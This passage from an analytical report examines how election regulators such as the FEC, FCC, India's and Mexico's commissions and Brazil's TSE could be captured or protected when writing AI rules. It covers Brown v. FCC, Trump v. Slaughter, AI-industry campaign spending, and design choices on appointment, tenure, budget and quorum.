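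Nicholas Kerr and Anna Lührmann (2017) used experts' ratings of how freely election bodies act in practice, rather than the bodies' legal independence. They found that the public trusted elections more where these bodies were more autonomous. This fits the Latin American finding better than Birch's, probably because the ratings already reflect whether politicians obey the law. But an expert who has just watched a clean election may assume that the body in charge was independent, which would bias the ratings.

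The effects cannot be combined into a single number, because some studies score election quality and others score voters' opinions, on different scales. The studies also concern how elections are run, so they only indirectly support letting commissions write AI rules.

### Brown v. FCC

*Brown v. FCC* is the best recent evidence on how an American telecom regulator handles a dispute between the political parties, though it concerns the price of television and radio advertising, not AI. The notice at issue came from the Media Bureau, which administers the Federal Communications Commission's rules on political programming and could issue a notice on AI in political advertisements in the same way.

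Under the Communications Act, stations must charge candidates the lowest rate they offer for comparable airtime during the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. On 30 March 2026 the bureau published a two-page notice telling stations that the rate also applies to advertisements a party pays for in coordination with a candidate. It also extended the rate to joint fundraising committees, through which candidates raise money with parties or other groups. The bureau called the notice a reminder of existing policy.

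The notice became much more valuable to parties in June, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what they may spend in coordination with their candidates (Inside Global Tech, *Fourth Circuit Sets Aside FCC Media Bureau Guidance on Lowest Unit Charge*, 2026). Until then, such spending had never exceeded 1% of the total in House races, according to a dissent in that case. Under the notice, parties could now get the candidates' discount on unlimited coordinated spending.

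On 29 April, four Democratic candidates for Congress, including Sherrod Brown of Ohio, asked the full commission to overturn the notice. It did nothing, and in June they went to a federal appeals court. Two Republican campaign committees joined the case to defend the notice. On 25 August, the Fourth Circuit set the notice aside by two votes to one in *Brown v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026).

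Judge Robert King's majority opinion relied on the statute's wording, which gives the discount for a candidate's "use" of a station. A party that buys an advertisement after consulting the candidate is itself using the station. The commission had written in 1992 that it had always limited the rate to candidates and their authorised campaign committees, and the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court in October 2025 that party spending did not qualify. The bureau could not cite any earlier guidance containing the rule in its "reminder".

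The FCC replied that, by law, the discount depends on who uses the airtime, regardless of who pays. Its *Brief for Respondents* (2026) argued that most stations already worked this way and cited public records suggesting that Brown's own coordinated advertisements had received the discount in 2024.

Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson made a strong procedural argument in dissent. Courts may review only the FCC's final orders, and the commissioners had not yet ruled on the candidates' request. Congress wanted officials appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate to take responsibility before judges step in. A court could order the commissioners to decide if they delayed too long, but two months did not qualify. Wilkinson also objected to changing the rules in the middle of an election year, after stations had given parties the rate throughout the primaries.

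Wilkinson's reading of the statute was also plausible. Everyone agreed that a candidate "uses" a station when the candidate's main campaign committee pays, so the word cannot refer only to the candidate's own money. Wilkinson thought any doubt should be settled in favour of political speech, and noted that both parties could claim the discount. The majority answered that neither side had raised the First Amendment.

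Judge James Wynn, who agreed with King, thought Wilkinson's view of procedure would give the agency a "get-out-of-review-free card". Under that view, a bureau could publish a binding notice, the commissioners could decline to rule on objections, and the notice would take effect without a court ever reviewing it. At the hearing on 7 August, the FCC's lawyer had conceded that the commission was very unlikely to act before the discount period began on 4 September. A week later the chairman proposed dismissing the candidates' request without deciding whether the notice was right.

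### What happened to the ruling

The Supreme Court suspended the ruling ten days later, on 4 September, in *National Republican Congressional Committee v. Brown* (2026), because the appeals court had probably acted too early. Every other appeals court to consider the question had required complainants to wait for the commission. The justices also found that the Republican committees would suffer harm that no refund could repair, since stations were already withdrawing the discount in the last weeks of the campaign. They did not decide who is entitled to the rate.

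The candidates then tried the remedy that Wilkinson had described. The FCC had begun taking public comments on their request, according to Wiley Rein's *FCC Seeks Comment on Application for Review of Lowest Unit Charge*, but had not ruled. On 7 October the appeals court ordered the FCC to decide within 48 hours, again by two votes to one. The panel also turned down requests from the FCC and the Republican committees, Keys (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects FCC bid to delay decision on political advertising rates*. Chief Justice John Roberts suspended the order the next day, in the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Brown* (2026). On 14 October the full Court called the order "inappropriate", noting that the candidates' request was only five months old. According to Roll Call's *Political ad rates case frozen through midterms* (2026), the dispute would probably last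 until well after the vote.

Wynn's prediction had largely come true. The notice applied from the first day of the discount period, although the only court to examine its legality had found it unlawful. The Supreme Court may well have been right about the statute, which sets no deadline for the commission and so lets it avoid review by delaying. Five months is a short time for an ordinary agency dispute, but it took this one into the last three weeks of the campaign.

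The notice gives a mixed result on Carpenter and Moss's test. The broadcasting industry did not capture the regulator, because the notice cost it money. A broadcasters' trade association asked the bureau to reconsider, and the bureau refused. Keys (2026) reports in *Supreme Court restores lower political ad rates for party committees* that Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner, said local stations and voters would bear the cost. If anyone captured the agency, it was a political party. The Republican committees defended the notice in court, but that does not prove they caused it, and Democrats could buy at the same rate. The commission's delay is the most suspicious fact, because it protected a rule that the chairman did not want to reconsider.

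Judges are open to the same suspicion. Democratic presidents had appointed the two judges in the majority, and a Republican had appointed Wilkinson. The Supreme Court's votes were less predictable by party. Ketanji Brown Jackson was the only justice to record a dissent in September, and only Sonia Sotomayor joined her in October, although Democrats had appointed three of the justices. Outsiders can check judges for bias because judges sign and explain their opinions, whereas the commissioners left no decision to examine.

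### A president who can fire commissioners

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not stop the president from dismissing members of agencies that exercise executive power. The ruling removed one of the main legal protections for American regulators. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed this protection. The case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law.

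Roberts defended the ruling on democratic grounds. Officials whom the president can dismiss "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people", he wrote, as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. This is a serious argument for most regulation, but it is weakest for election rules, because the president leads one of the competing parties. When the Court let the dismissal stand temporarily in 2025, Justice Elena Kagan warned that such removals could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

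The Court treated the central bank differently. On the same day, it let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, stay in office while her case continues. The vote was five to four, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy 2026) describes the ruling as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. American election regulators have no such exception, although the argument for an independent central bank also applies to them.

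Members of the FCC and the FEC had little protection from dismissal even before *Slaughter*. The agencies' founding statutes do not say that the president needs a reason to dismiss a member, and Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, told a Senate hearing in December 2025 that his agency was not formally independent. After *Slaughter*, Ellen Weintraub's claim that Trump fired her from the FEC illegally looks very weak.

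A president who fired every member from the opposing party could keep a quorum of allies at the FCC but not at the FEC. One party may hold three of the FCC's five seats, and three members make a quorum. The same firings at the FEC would leave at most three members, one short of a quorum.

The FCC's staff can also act when the commissioners cannot, because a bureau can issue a notice like the one in *Brown* without a commissioner's vote. For about two weeks in June 2025, departures left the commission with two members and no quorum, and its bureaus kept working under the authority the commission had delegated to them.

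Roberts left Congress one option, which is to create independent agencies that help with its own functions, as Democracy Docket reported. Congress may not impose such agencies on the president. A body that tested chatbots and published the results for Congress might qualify. It could not fine anyone, because the Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that a commission whose members Congress appoints may not enforce the law.

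### The AI industry's election money

AI companies and their investors can also try to influence the politicians who choose regulators and write laws. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise unlimited money as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates). It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta set up its own political committees and, according to reports in early 2026, planned to spend about $65 million on state races.

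One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Attacking the author of a law sends a warning to other legislators, even those in safe seats. But the industry was not united. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

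Groups on both sides said openly that they aimed to influence policy, but harm to the public is harder to show. Their campaigns were about AI regulation in general, and labels on election deepfakes were at most a small part of it. The clearest sign of capture would be Congress overriding state AI laws without replacing them, after the industry had funded the campaigns of the members who voted to do so. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation suggests that money had not bought that result by then, but most of the spending came after the vote.

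The June ruling on party spending may open another route for company money. The Campaign Legal Center's *Supreme Court Amicus Brief* (2026) argues that, because of other recent changes in campaign finance law, the FCC's notice would in effect let super PACs buy airtime at the discounted rate for candidates. Gomez made a similar complaint about wealthy donors pooling their money. Wilkinson's dissent points out that the rules against "earmarking" remain an obstacle. Under these rules, money that a donor routes through a party to a particular candidate counts against the donor's limit for that candidate.

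Some countries keep most company money out of campaigns. Brazil's Supreme Court banned corporate donations to campaigns in 2015, and South Korea has banned them since 2004. An AI company that wants to influence Brazilian rules has to sway legislators and the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) through lobbying, cooperation agreements and control of technical information. American legislatures are therefore more exposed to industry money than Brazilian ones, but a court or commission that depends on companies for its evidence is exposed to their influence in both countries.

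### Appointment, tenure, budget and quorum

Lawyers who design commissions rely mostly on rules about who chooses the members and who can remove them. Five bodies show how much these rules differ.

| Body | Who chooses the members | Can the executive dismiss them? | What happens when seats are empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEC | President and Senate, at most three of six from one party | Yes | It cannot act with fewer than four |
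| FCC | President and Senate, at most three of five from one party | Yes | The commissioners need three, but staff bureaus carry on |
| India's Election Commission | Prime minister, a minister and the opposition leader recommend | Not on its own; Parliament must vote to remove the chief | The chief can act alone |
| Mexico's National Electoral Institute | Two-thirds of the lower house | No | The house fills them by lot if it cannot agree |
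| TSE | The Supreme Court and another high court elect five; the president picks two from a list | No | Substitutes chosen in the same way sit instead |

Requiring a large majority for appointments stops one party from choosing regulators alone, unless that party wins the majority itself. Mexico's governing party and its allies, for example, have held more than two-thirds of the lower house since September 2024. In 2010 Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, held two-thirds of the seats in parliament and filled all five places on the new Media Council, which regulates broadcasting, with its own nominees for nine-year terms. Long terms protect partisan members from later governments as well as honest members from a hostile one, so a country that strengthens tenure before fixing appointments may make capture permanent.

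The TSE's short terms have the opposite drawback, because a group that wants to change the court's direction doesn't have to wait long.

Choosing members by lot makes bargaining and party loyalty less useful for winning seats. Mexico's lower house did this in March 2023, when it failed to agree on who should fill four seats at the electoral institute, including the presidency. A technical committee had drawn up the shortlists, so a party seeking influence would try to pressure that committee.

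Control of an institution's budget can undo all of these protections. In early 2023, Mexico's Congress passed laws that would have cut the institute's staff drastically without dismissing any voting members. The Supreme Court struck the laws down that year because legislators had rushed them through without proper debate. Canada's chief electoral officer can by law draw the cost of an election directly from public funds, so a government cannot cut off the office's money in an election year without first changing the law. A budget guarantee matters even more for AI rules than for counting votes, because testing chatbots takes specialists who can earn far more at the companies they test.

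A high quorum guards against control by one party but makes a commission easier to shut down. Substitute members, as in Brazil, avoid most of this problem because a vacancy doesn't change the number of votes or how the people casting them are chosen. Congress could give the FEC substitutes by statute, but after *Slaughter* a president could dismiss them too.
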